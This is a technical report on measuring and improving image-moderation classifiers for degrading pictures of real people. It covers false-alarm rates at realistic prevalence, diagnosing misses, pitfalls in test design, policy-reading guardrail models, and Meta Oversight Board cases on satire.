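Half of the pictures in the matched pairs are degrading, so a much larger share of the classifier's flags are correct than would be on a platform, where degrading pictures are rarer. The table applies the classifier's 27% recall and 5% false positive rate to a million pictures.

| Share of pictures that are degrading | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
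|---|---|---|---|
| Half, as in the pairs | 135,000 | 25,000 | 84% |
| 1 in 10 | 27,000 | 45,000 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 2,700 | 49,500 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 270 | 49,950 | 0.5% |

If one picture in 1,000 is degrading, reviewers would have to look at about 186 flagged pictures to find one that deserved the flag. That many false flags would rule out removing flagged pictures automatically.

One in 1,000 is a plausible order of magnitude. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) put the prevalence of bullying and harassment at 0.14–0.15% on Facebook and 0.05–0.06% on Instagram. Those figures are old, and they cover all bullying, including text, so degrading pictures may be rarer. Degrading pictures would be more common among posts that users have reported. If one reported picture in ten were degrading, more than a third of the flags would be correct, and the classifier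 could help decide which reports people review first.

For half of the flags to be correct at a prevalence of one in 1,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.03% with no loss of recall. Testing on 200 harmless pictures can't confirm a rate that low, because even if the classifier flagged none of them, the Wilson interval would allow a true rate of almost 2%.

Even much larger samples leave some doubt. *FARE* (2026), a paper on detecting when a provider has secretly swapped its image generator, calculates the error for a threshold set on 10,000 images. With a target false positive rate of 0.1%, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.048% to 0.171%.

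### Finding the cause of each miss

The hypothetical classifier missed 146 degrading pictures, and the fix depends on why it missed each one. The tester first sets aside any picture that the company's policy permits, or prohibits only after the person depicted reports it. For the rest, checking the possible causes in a fixed order works best. For example, if no category describes a picture, lowering the threshold can only catch it by chance and add false alarms.

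| Order | Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No category describes the picture | Add a rule that describes it | The classifier now flags the degrading version and still passes the harmless one |
| 2 | The category covers only certain people | Remove the limit from the rule, or compare people inside and outside it | The verdict depends on who is in the picture |
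| 3 | The score is below the threshold | Compare the scores of the two versions, then lower the threshold | The degrading version scores clearly higher |
| 4 | Context is missing | Add the person's name, the caption or an ordinary photograph | The classifier flags the degrading version only when it has the context |

If none of these tests changes the verdict, the classifier probably fails to detect the degrading element or to connect it with the rule. Fixing this detection gap requires more training or a better model.

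A classifier may miss a depiction because none of its categories cover it. A tester can check for this by adding a rule, but only if the classifier reads a policy. For a service with fixed categories, the tester has to judge from the category definitions and accepted input types.

If the new rule has no effect, the classifier may be unable to recognise a pig's snout, or it may be ignoring the rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models ignore policies. It paired 265 images with different policies, so that nearly every image was acceptable under some and prohibited under others. Its "policy shift score" gives a model credit only when it handles these changes correctly.

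| Model | Average F1, out of 100 | Policy shift score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, larger model | 76.9 | 72.1 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a respectable F1 but rarely changes its verdict when the policy changes. On one half of the benchmark, its F1 of 65.9 is about what flagging every image would score. None of the benchmark's seven risk categories covers ridicule, so the scores measure only how well models follow a changed rule.

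The tester can separate the two explanations with a rule about something easy to see, such as "flag any picture of a person wearing a hat". If the classifier flags the hats but not the snouts, it uses the rules but has trouble with snouts. If it flags neither, the tester still can't tell whether it has trouble with snouts and should try a different classifier. Other recent benchmarks could supply more such checks. *SingGuard* (2026) includes 2,000 examples with newly supplied rules, and *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tests classifiers on policies that were not in their training data.

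**A category may cover only certain people.** For example, a hate category may be limited to protected groups, and a defamation category to living people. To check whether such a limit caused a miss, the tester can delete the limiting words from the policy and run the picture again if the classifier reads a policy. With a fixed classifier, the tester can compare results for people inside and outside the limit. The example set has equal numbers of public figures and private adults for this comparison.

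Suppose the picture with the snout scores 0.35 for harassment, which is below the threshold, and the harmless version scores 0.02. The classifier has responded to the snout, and lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the picture. If both versions score 0.02, no threshold can separate them.

The tester then has to measure recall and the false positive rate again, on pictures that weren't used to choose the new threshold. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on controlling errors in image classification, describes a good procedure to follow. The researchers fix the candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels, then choose among them using separate calibration images. If no threshold meets the target, they report the error rate as undefined, not as zero.

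A classifier may miss ridicule because it lacks context, such as who the person is, what she normally looks like or what the caption says. The tester should add each piece of context separately and to both versions of the pair. Otherwise, a block on the person's name, like OpenAI's block on King, could be mistaken for recognition of the ridicule.

Meta's rule allows pictures that liken public figures to animals or objects. If the company follows that rule and, for example, 17 of the 28 missed pictures of this type show public figures, the classifier was right to pass those 17. Its flags on the other three pictures of public figures are false positives. Of the 20 pictures of private adults, it flagged nine and missed 11, so its recall on prohibited pictures of this type is 45%, not 30%.

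The company has a harassment category that covers private adults, so the first two causes don't apply to the 11 misses. Suppose lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches five of them, adding the person's name catches two more, and nothing catches the last four. Only those four clearly require a better model. But with 20 pictures, the interval around the 45% catch rate runs from about 26% to 66%, so the company would need to test more pictures before spending much money on any remedy.

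Comparing several classifiers can also help identify the cause of misses. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compares safety classifiers of very different sizes. On the three weakest of seven categories, all five models had F1 scores between about 0.29 and 0.42. The paper attributes the low scores to the category definitions rather than the models' capacity. That is a reasonable suspicion when large and small models fail on the same categories, but some of the small models learned from a larger model's labels and may have inherited its mistakes.

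### Faults in the test itself

A tester can also get a wrong score by crediting the classifier with work that another part of the system did. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* system card lists the language model's refusals separately from the blocking of inputs and finished images. If a tester asks a generator for 200 degrading pictures and gets 146, the image classifier may have blocked all of the other 54 or none of them.

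Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how misleading the combined count can be. They tested vision-language models protected by a text-only safety classifier, and counted the classifier's blocks separately from the models' own refusals. The classifier accounted for 0% of the total when the harmful request arrived as an image, and for 41–45% and 99% in two settings where it arrived as text. All three settings would look the same in a normal results table. In another comparison, one protected system refused all 100 requests and another refused 91. The first system's classifier produced 99 of its refusals, and the second's produced none.

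Anyone who runs the system can separate the counts without extra work, because the classifier's blocks use a fixed message, but an outside tester may not be able to. The simplest solution is to submit finished pictures directly to the classifier, if the company allows it.

Refusals can also distort tests of vision-language models used as classifiers. In UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues counted a model's refusal as a verdict of "unsafe". That makes sense if the content triggered a safeguard, but a model might also refuse because it avoids commenting on photographs of real people. It would then refuse both versions of a pair, and a tester who looked only at the degrading versions would report very high recall. Testers should count refusals, errors and empty answers separately.

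A company may change its classifier during a test without disclosing it. OpenAI plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously and warns developers that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card likewise describes continuous improvements to the safety classifier and the policies. Testers of the moderation service should request a dated version instead of the latest one, an option described on OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page. Published scores can also be old. OpenAI released its information sheet for the dated version in June 2026, but the tests it reports are from September 2024.

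When no dated version is available, the tester can run the same pictures at the beginning and end of the test and compare the scores. To judge whether a change is serious, the tester can use the rule in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), which treats a fixed threshold as damaged if an update to the underlying model at least doubles the false positive rate or cuts it by at least half. For the invented classifier, that would mean going from 10 flagged harmless versions to 20 or more, or to five or fewer. McNemar's test also works here. If the updated classifier flagged the same 10 pictures and 10 new ones, the exact version of the test would give a p-value of about 0.002.

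Changes in how a company measures harm can have a similar effect. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company's next reports will use AI tools to help measure how common violating content is. If the published rate for bullying then changes, some of the change may come from the new method.

Testers often use a language model to decide which generated pictures are degrading. If that model misses many of the same pictures as the classifier, as a model from the same family may, the measured recall will be too high. Suppose the classifier flags 40 of 100 degrading pictures, and a related model acting as judge recognises those 40 and only 10 others. The tester would then report a recall of 40 out of 50, or 80%, when the true figure is 40%.

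*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) warns that language models used as judges can be sensitive to prompting, model bias and misleading framing. It also cites an audit against 6,642 human-checked labels, in which the judges did substantially worse on out-of-distribution data and ambiguous material. Degrading pictures are often ambiguous, so judges may do worse on them too.

Using judges from several companies helps. Zhang and colleagues rescored their results with three judges from three providers, and every reported difference kept its direction, although the absolute levels depended on the judge. But judges can all give the same wrong label, so people should label at least a sample.

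Song and colleagues limited the judges' role in another way. They had three models describe facts about each image, such as whether it contained a real weapon, and then applied fixed rules to those facts to reach a verdict. A tester could similarly ask a model whether the person is shown with a pig's snout, then use the labelling guide and human judgment to decide whether the picture is degrading.

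The choice of scoring method can matter more than the choice of prompts. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five text benchmarks and scored the answers to each one's prompts with its own scoring method and those of the other four. One benchmark's own method rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while another method rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe. Across 13 models, changing the scoring method generally affected the results more than changing the prompts did, though the researchers call this suggestive because the sample was small.

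They also compared how the benchmarks ranked the models within each category of harm, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence. Whether one model appears to handle harassment better than another may therefore depend on which benchmark the tester used.

### What a report must disclose

Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing the full scoring configuration, including the judge, its instructions, the policy text and the threshold. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, call for tests tied to fixed model versions and for transparent reporting of sources. For a test of degrading depictions, the report should include:

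- The classifier's name and version, the dates of the first and last runs, and any sign that it changed between them.
- The exact policy and category definitions, and whether the classifier received an image, a caption, a name or a combination.
- The threshold, and the data that the tester used to choose it.
- The number of pairs of each type, who appears in them, how people labelled them and how far the labellers agreed.
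- The number of pictures flagged in each type, with an interval, and the false positives in each group of harmless controls.
- All four pair counts: flagged only in the degrading version, only in the harmless version, in both and in neither.
- The category cited for each flag, and recall with and without incidental catches.
- Separate counts for refused prompts, blocked inputs, blocked outputs, errors and empty answers.
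- The assumed share of degrading pictures behind any claim about how many flags would be correct on a platform.
- The number of misses with each cause, and the number of pictures that the policy permitted.
- Any model that served as a judge, its instructions, its agreement with people, and the results with a judge from another company.
- Every threshold, prompt and scoring method that the tester tried, including those that gave worse results.

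The degrading pictures should stay private, but the tester can publish a table with one row per picture, giving its type, labels, scores and verdict but not the person's name. Other researchers could then recalculate the intervals, change the threshold or weight the five types differently without seeing the pictures.

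## Closing a gap without suppressing satire

The remedy for a miss depends on its cause. If no category covers the picture, the company needs a new rule. If a category covers only certain people, the company has to decide whether it wants that limit. If the score fell just under the threshold, the company may need to change the threshold, and if the classifier lacked context, the company has to supply it from outside the picture. Only the remaining misses need a better-trained model.

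Any of these changes can also make the classifier flag cartoons and jokes that the policy allows, so the company should measure how often this happens as well as the gain in recall.

### Adding a rule that the classifier reads

Xu and colleagues designed SafeVision so that an operator can add a category without retraining the model. The operator writes a definition, which a language model rewrites in the format SafeVision uses. The operator also supplies a few written examples, each describing an imaginary picture and giving the correct verdict with a reason. SafeVision receives each uploaded picture with the categories, definitions and examples, and returns a category and a short reason. Because the examples contain no images, the operator can explain a rule against ridicule without making a degrading picture of anyone.

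The larger SafeVision model did best with four examples and got worse with too many. The smaller one tended to use the categories from its training, even when the prompt defined new ones.

Xu and colleagues tested the larger model on eight categories they considered new, including bullying, gambling and cults. It did about as well as general-purpose vision-language models and much better than LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3. But bullying was not entirely new, because the "Hate" class in the training data already included bullying an individual. Even on that class, SafeVision's recall was only 57%, or 41 of 72 test images. Images it flagged under another category counted as misses, so it might stop more than 57% of such images in practice.

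LlavaGuard is less flexible. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, an operator can exempt one of its nine categories or adjust the rules within it, but can't add a new one. To cover the image of the colleague with the pig's snout, the operator would have to widen the existing humiliation category beyond protected groups.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy in the same way but classifies text. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for policy-reading classifiers, gives it the policy and the content through separate channels. This should make the model less likely to mistake a caption such as "parody is allowed here" for a rule.

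In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, gpt-oss-safeguard had to apply several policies to each text, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger version was correct 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. These scores understate accuracy on each policy, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only 47% of the time.

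OpenAI's *introducing gpt oss safeguard* recommends the model for nuanced subjects where developers have too few examples to train a classifier and can accept slower answers. Ridicule is such a subject, but someone would first have to describe each picture in text, and the model could not flag a degrading detail, such as a pig's snout, if the description left it out.

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a newer model that accepts images and either a free-form policy or a custom list of categories. With custom policies for five scenarios, its F1 ranged from 0.72 for a game to 1.00 for language learning. Having the model reason before answering raised the game score to 0.83 but lowered the score for a film scenario from 0.86 to 0.73, so an operator should test both settings.

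### How well models follow new rules

Song and colleagues provide the clearest figures for images. They tested models on two sets of rules, one from the same families as the rules used to train PolicyShiftGuard and one held back from training. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Accuracy on familiar rules | Accuracy on held-back rules |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard, larger model | 86.3% | 69.9% |
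| PolicyShiftGuard, smaller model | 86.6% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1% | 78.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| People | 88.0% | 90.0% |

Only PolicyShiftGuard had seen any of the rules before, and it lost much of its advantage on the rules that were held back. Gemini 3 Flash did best on those but still got more than one in five verdicts wrong. Newer general-purpose models may do better, but adding a paragraph about ridicule to the rules may not close the gap.

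When a model fails to apply a rule, training on contrasting policies can help. Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard with the same image under a policy that allowed it and one that prohibited it, and penalised the model unless its "unsafe" score was clearly higher under the prohibiting policy. Without this penalty, the larger model's average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2. An operator could train on the pig's snout example in the same way, using one policy that permits animal comparisons and one that prohibits them.

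Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on the rules of the social network Bluesky. They labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts, including 1,000 chosen at random, of which 27 (2.7%) broke the rules. On the random posts, Bluesky's own moderation caught 12% of the violations and flagged no other posts. Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, caught 67%, and 55% of its flags were correct. These figures are rough because the random sample had so few violations.

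The models flagged roughly half as many posts when given detailed rules with exceptions as when given short category descriptions. This suggests that writing out exceptions for satire could be worthwhile. But two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, often disagreed about whether a post was "rude" or safe. Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen3.5 tended to cite the exceptions.

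A new paragraph in a long policy may also have no effect. Majumdar and colleagues asked the models to cite the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated. Gemma 4 never cited about half of the 177 rules, though some of those may not have applied to any of the posts.

### Two wordings for altered bodies and faces

Suppose an operator wants a rule for type 2, the altered body or face, and is choosing between these two:

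- Wording A: "Flag any picture that makes a real person's face or body look worse than it is."
- Wording B: "Flag a realistic picture that changes an identifiable person's face or body, compared with the reference photograph, if the caption or style draws attention to the change. Allow drawings, costumes, stage make-up and medical pictures."

The table shows what each wording requires, assuming that the classifier applies it correctly.

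| Picture | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| The emaciated Miley Cyrus, with its caption | Flag | Flag |
| The same picture without a caption | Flag | Allow, unless the style makes a spectacle of her |
| The larger Cyrus, with its caption | Unclear | Flag |
| A newspaper cartoon of a president with an enormous jaw | Flag | Allow |
| A cruel drawing of a colleague with an enormous nose | Flag | Allow |
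| A friend made bald in a photograph, with a birthday joke about his hair | Flag | Flag |

Wording A is unclear about the larger Cyrus because applying it requires judging whether a heavier body looks "worse", and a yes would repeat the insult. Wording B avoids that judgement and allows the newspaper cartoon, but it also allows the drawing of the colleague. The operator could limit the exception to drawings of public officials, but the classifier would then have to identify who is in the picture.

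Neither wording helps with the birthday joke, because the friend's consent isn't visible. Wording B also depends on a reference photograph, and a classifier that screens uploads usually doesn't have one.

### What other systems can supply

The target can report a picture to establish that she objects and that the event never happened. Most of the burden falls on her, because she has to find the picture, identify herself to the company and explain why it hurts. Experts whom the Oversight Board consulted about sexualised deepfakes said that victims benefit most from rapid removal and from ways to flag content that don't rely on self-reporting.

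On Facebook and Instagram, only users in Texas and Florida have a reporting form that lists deepfake intimate imagery as a reason, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*. With a similar option for humiliating fakes, reviewers would at least know what to look for.

Likeness matching reduces how much a person has to search for pictures of herself. She enrols by supplying photographs of her face, which the system converts into a string of numbers called a template. It then computes templates for the faces in new uploads and alerts her, or a reviewer, when one is close enough to hers. A match shows only that she is probably in the picture, so flattering fakes and real news photographs will match as well. An added pig's snout may hide enough of her face to prevent a match.

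The system also intrudes on the privacy of people who never enrolled, because it has to scan their faces to rule them out. A leaked face template is harder to replace than a leaked password. European data protection law gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people, partly for such reasons.

False matches add up as well. If 10,000 people enrol and users upload a million faces, the system makes 10 billion comparisons. Even if it wrongly matched one pair in a million, it would produce 10,000 false matches. An operator could limit scanning to pictures that somebody has reported or another classifier has flagged, but would then miss some fakes that nobody has noticed.

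Consent records would help with cases like the comedian who commissions a picture of himself as a pig. The generator could store his permission and link the image file to it. The record should specify the picture and its use, because consent to a tour poster doesn't cover a stranger's mocking post. These records would store people's identities alongside the embarrassing pictures they approved. Most birthday caricatures will never have a record, so a classifier can't treat a missing one as a refusal.

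Human reviewers can combine all this information, but their time is expensive. If one in 1,000 pictures were degrading, the hypothetical classifier in the previous section would flag about 50,000 of a million. At a minute each, reviewers would need about 840 hours to check them and would find 270 degrading pictures. They would also see many private photographs that the classifier had flagged by mistake.

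A capable model could screen the posts first. Majumdar and colleagues spent up to $49 running Gemini 3.5 with the most detailed policy on 4,000 posts, so 50,000 would cost roughly $600. People would then review what remained, with the target's report and reference photograph beside the picture.

### Three cases of ridicule

An operator can measure how much lawful ridicule a classifier change suppresses by collecting a few hundred cartoons, parodies and mocking edits that the policy permits, and counting how many the classifier flags before and after the change. Ordinary harmless posts aren't enough for this test. None of the four main models that Majumdar and colleagues tested flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, but such posts are unlikely to include much mockery. Three cases involving Meta show what a better set should contain.

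In August 2024, a Facebook user posted a version of the poster for the comedy *Dumb and Dumber* that replaced the actors' faces with those of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, the Democratic candidates for president and vice president. As in the original, the two figures were pinching each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed the post under its rule against derogatory sexualised images. After the Oversight Board raised the case, Meta restored the post and explained that it doesn't consider such pinching sexual activity.

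The Oversight Board called the poster "a commonplace satirical image of prominent politicians" and warned that enforcing the bullying policy too broadly could suppress criticism of candidates. Its summary decision sets no precedent, but the case is a useful test of any new rule. The poster shows invented ridiculous conduct by two real people, so a rule against type 5 would cover it unless the rule exempted candidates. Without that exemption, the enforcement that Meta treated as a mistake would be correct.

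The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a cartoon that parodies the crest of Colombia's national police and shows three officers beating a person on the ground. A user posted it in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. Sixteen months later, Meta removed it automatically because it matched an image in one of its banks of prohibited content.

Such a bank stores a "hash", a string of data computed from an image, and the system looks for matches among new or existing posts. Depending on the bank's settings, it can delete a match, put a warning screen over it or leave it alone. A human reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations, even though Meta's process required two reviewers to agree. Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 of the appeals. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month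 later nobody had removed the cartoon from the bank, and it stayed there until the Oversight Board took up the case.

The cartoon shows no identifiable person, but the same technique could be used to remove copies of a degrading picture after the target complains. It would also repeat any mistake across every copy, and it doesn't distinguish a mocking post from a news report that reproduces the picture. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, the Board recommended reassessing banked images when users win many appeals, and Meta agreed to implement this in part. Operators can also use a bank to protect satire, by storing permitted cartoons with an instruction not to remove them.

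The Oversight Board never decided the third case. In November 2025, a Facebook page posted an eight-second video, apparently made with AI, of the Hungarian opposition leader Péter Magyar in an exaggerated rage. It received more than 100,000 views, and 209 users reported it. Meta sent one of those reports for review, and an automated decision left the video up. The Board accepted an appeal in April 2026, shortly after Magyar's party won the election, but dropped the case on 12 May because the user had deleted the post (Oversight Board, *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*, 2026).

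In *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026), Meta said the video seemed "intended for comedic effect" and was therefore unlikely to carry a particularly high risk of deceiving the public. It decided that the video didn't need an AI label. EFCSN (2026), a European network of fact-checkers, disagreed in a public comment, arguing that realistic AI satire should carry a label if people could reasonably take it as real, and that a label doesn't spoil the joke.

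A label is a good compromise for politicians because the ridicule stays up. It would do much less for a private person, who would still be humiliated.

### Whom wider rules protect

Opponents of wider rules fear that such rules would mostly protect the powerful. They can cite *Hustler v. Falwell*, in which the Supreme Court objected to subjective standards. The Colombian cartoon supports their fear, since a system meant to stop dangerous organisations removed criticism of the police. A classifier with a rule against degradation would make such mistakes more often, because political cartoons are meant to degrade their subjects.

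Supporters of wider rules respond that the current ones already limit speech, because people who expect ridicule stop speaking in public. The Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) says the campaigner in the altered health video faced "widespread abuse online about her appearance" after giving one news interview. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, received 106 cases of content targeting women in the first half of 2026 and says platforms have become slower to respond to reports. The SMEX cases cover many kinds of abuse, and none of this evidence measures how many women withdrew from public life because of degrading pictures.

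The Hungarian video complicates the argument about power. According to EFCSN, the person who posted it was associated with Megafon, a network of pro-Fidesz influencers, and Fidesz was the governing party at the time. A rule against such videos would have protected an opposition leader from the government's supporters, but it would also have protected him from his critics after he became prime minister about six months later.

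Both sides have a point, but their strongest examples involve different people. A presidential candidate has many more ways to respond to a silly poster than a volunteer who gave one interview. This supports broad restrictions on depictions of private people and those with limited fame, and narrow restrictions for politicians, with labels on realistic fakes that could mislead voters.

### Choosing a threshold for each group

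If the policy permits a picture, the classifier should not apply the rule to it at any threshold. But the classifier will still misjudge some pictures, and the harm from its mistakes depends on the target. Let F be the cost of wrongly flagging a picture and M the cost of missing a prohibited one. If p is the probability that the picture is prohibited, flagging it does less expected harm than passing it when:

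p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a company considers missing a prohibited picture of a private adult three times as bad as wrongly flagging an acceptable one. Its threshold for private adults is then 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If it considers wrongly flagging satire of a politician nine times as bad as missing a prohibited picture of one, its threshold for politicians is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. These weights are moral and political judgements, and the company should publish them.

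The invented figures below show the effect.

| Threshold | Prohibited pictures of private adults flagged | Permitted satire of politicians flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| 0.5 | 45 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
| 0.9 | 14 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

With a threshold of 0.25 for everyone, the company would flag 41 of the 100 satirical pictures. With separate thresholds, it would flag three and still catch 62 of the pictures of private adults. However, it would miss most prohibited pictures of politicians, such as one of a senator in wet trousers, and would have to rely on reports to find them.

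The formula assumes that scores are accurate probabilities, meaning that about a quarter of the pictures that score 0.25 are in fact prohibited. A test set in which half the pictures are degrading can't confirm this, so the company has to check the scores against a labelled sample of real uploads.

The company also has to know who is in the picture. It could identify many politicians without face recognition by checking captions against a list of officials' names. For people it can't identify, it could use the lower threshold but send flagged pictures to a reviewer instead of blocking them. It should also ignore fame that comes from the abuse, or the campaigner would lose protection as the videos mocking her spread.

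### Retesting on fresh pictures

A change can improve the score on the original test set without helping much elsewhere. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* reports that QwenGuard, a version of LlavaGuard built on Alibaba's Qwen model, scored 84.6 out of 100 on its own developers' benchmark but 32.8 on a new one with five different policies. Another model, trained on the same images with a method that rewarded correct verdicts under varying policies, scored lower on the first benchmark (71.8) but higher on the second (45.6).

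An operator who has reworded a rule after studying the classifier's misses therefore needs new pictures to test it. These should show different people in different scenes, with captions written by somebody who hasn't seen the classifier's mistakes. The set also needs new satire, because an exception that covers the *Dumb and Dumber* poster may not cover an unfamiliar joke. If the prompt's written examples describe the Cyrus fakes, those fakes can no longer be used as test items.

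Before running the test, the operator should set a target, such as recall of at least 50% on altered bodies and no more than five extra flags among 200 satirical pictures. Suppose the new rule raises recall on the original pictures from 6 of 40 to 24 of 40, but catches only 14 of 40 fresh ones. The better estimate of its recall is then 35% (Wilson interval 22% to 50%), which misses the target. Running the old rule on the same fresh pictures would show how much the new rule improved recall.

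The other four types need retesting too, because adding text to a policy can change verdicts on unrelated pictures. When Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of Bluesky's policy the models received, 4–5% of the verdicts changed. If the operator rewords the rule again in response to the fresh results, the pictures that produced those results have become part of the tuning, and the next version must be tested on new ones.
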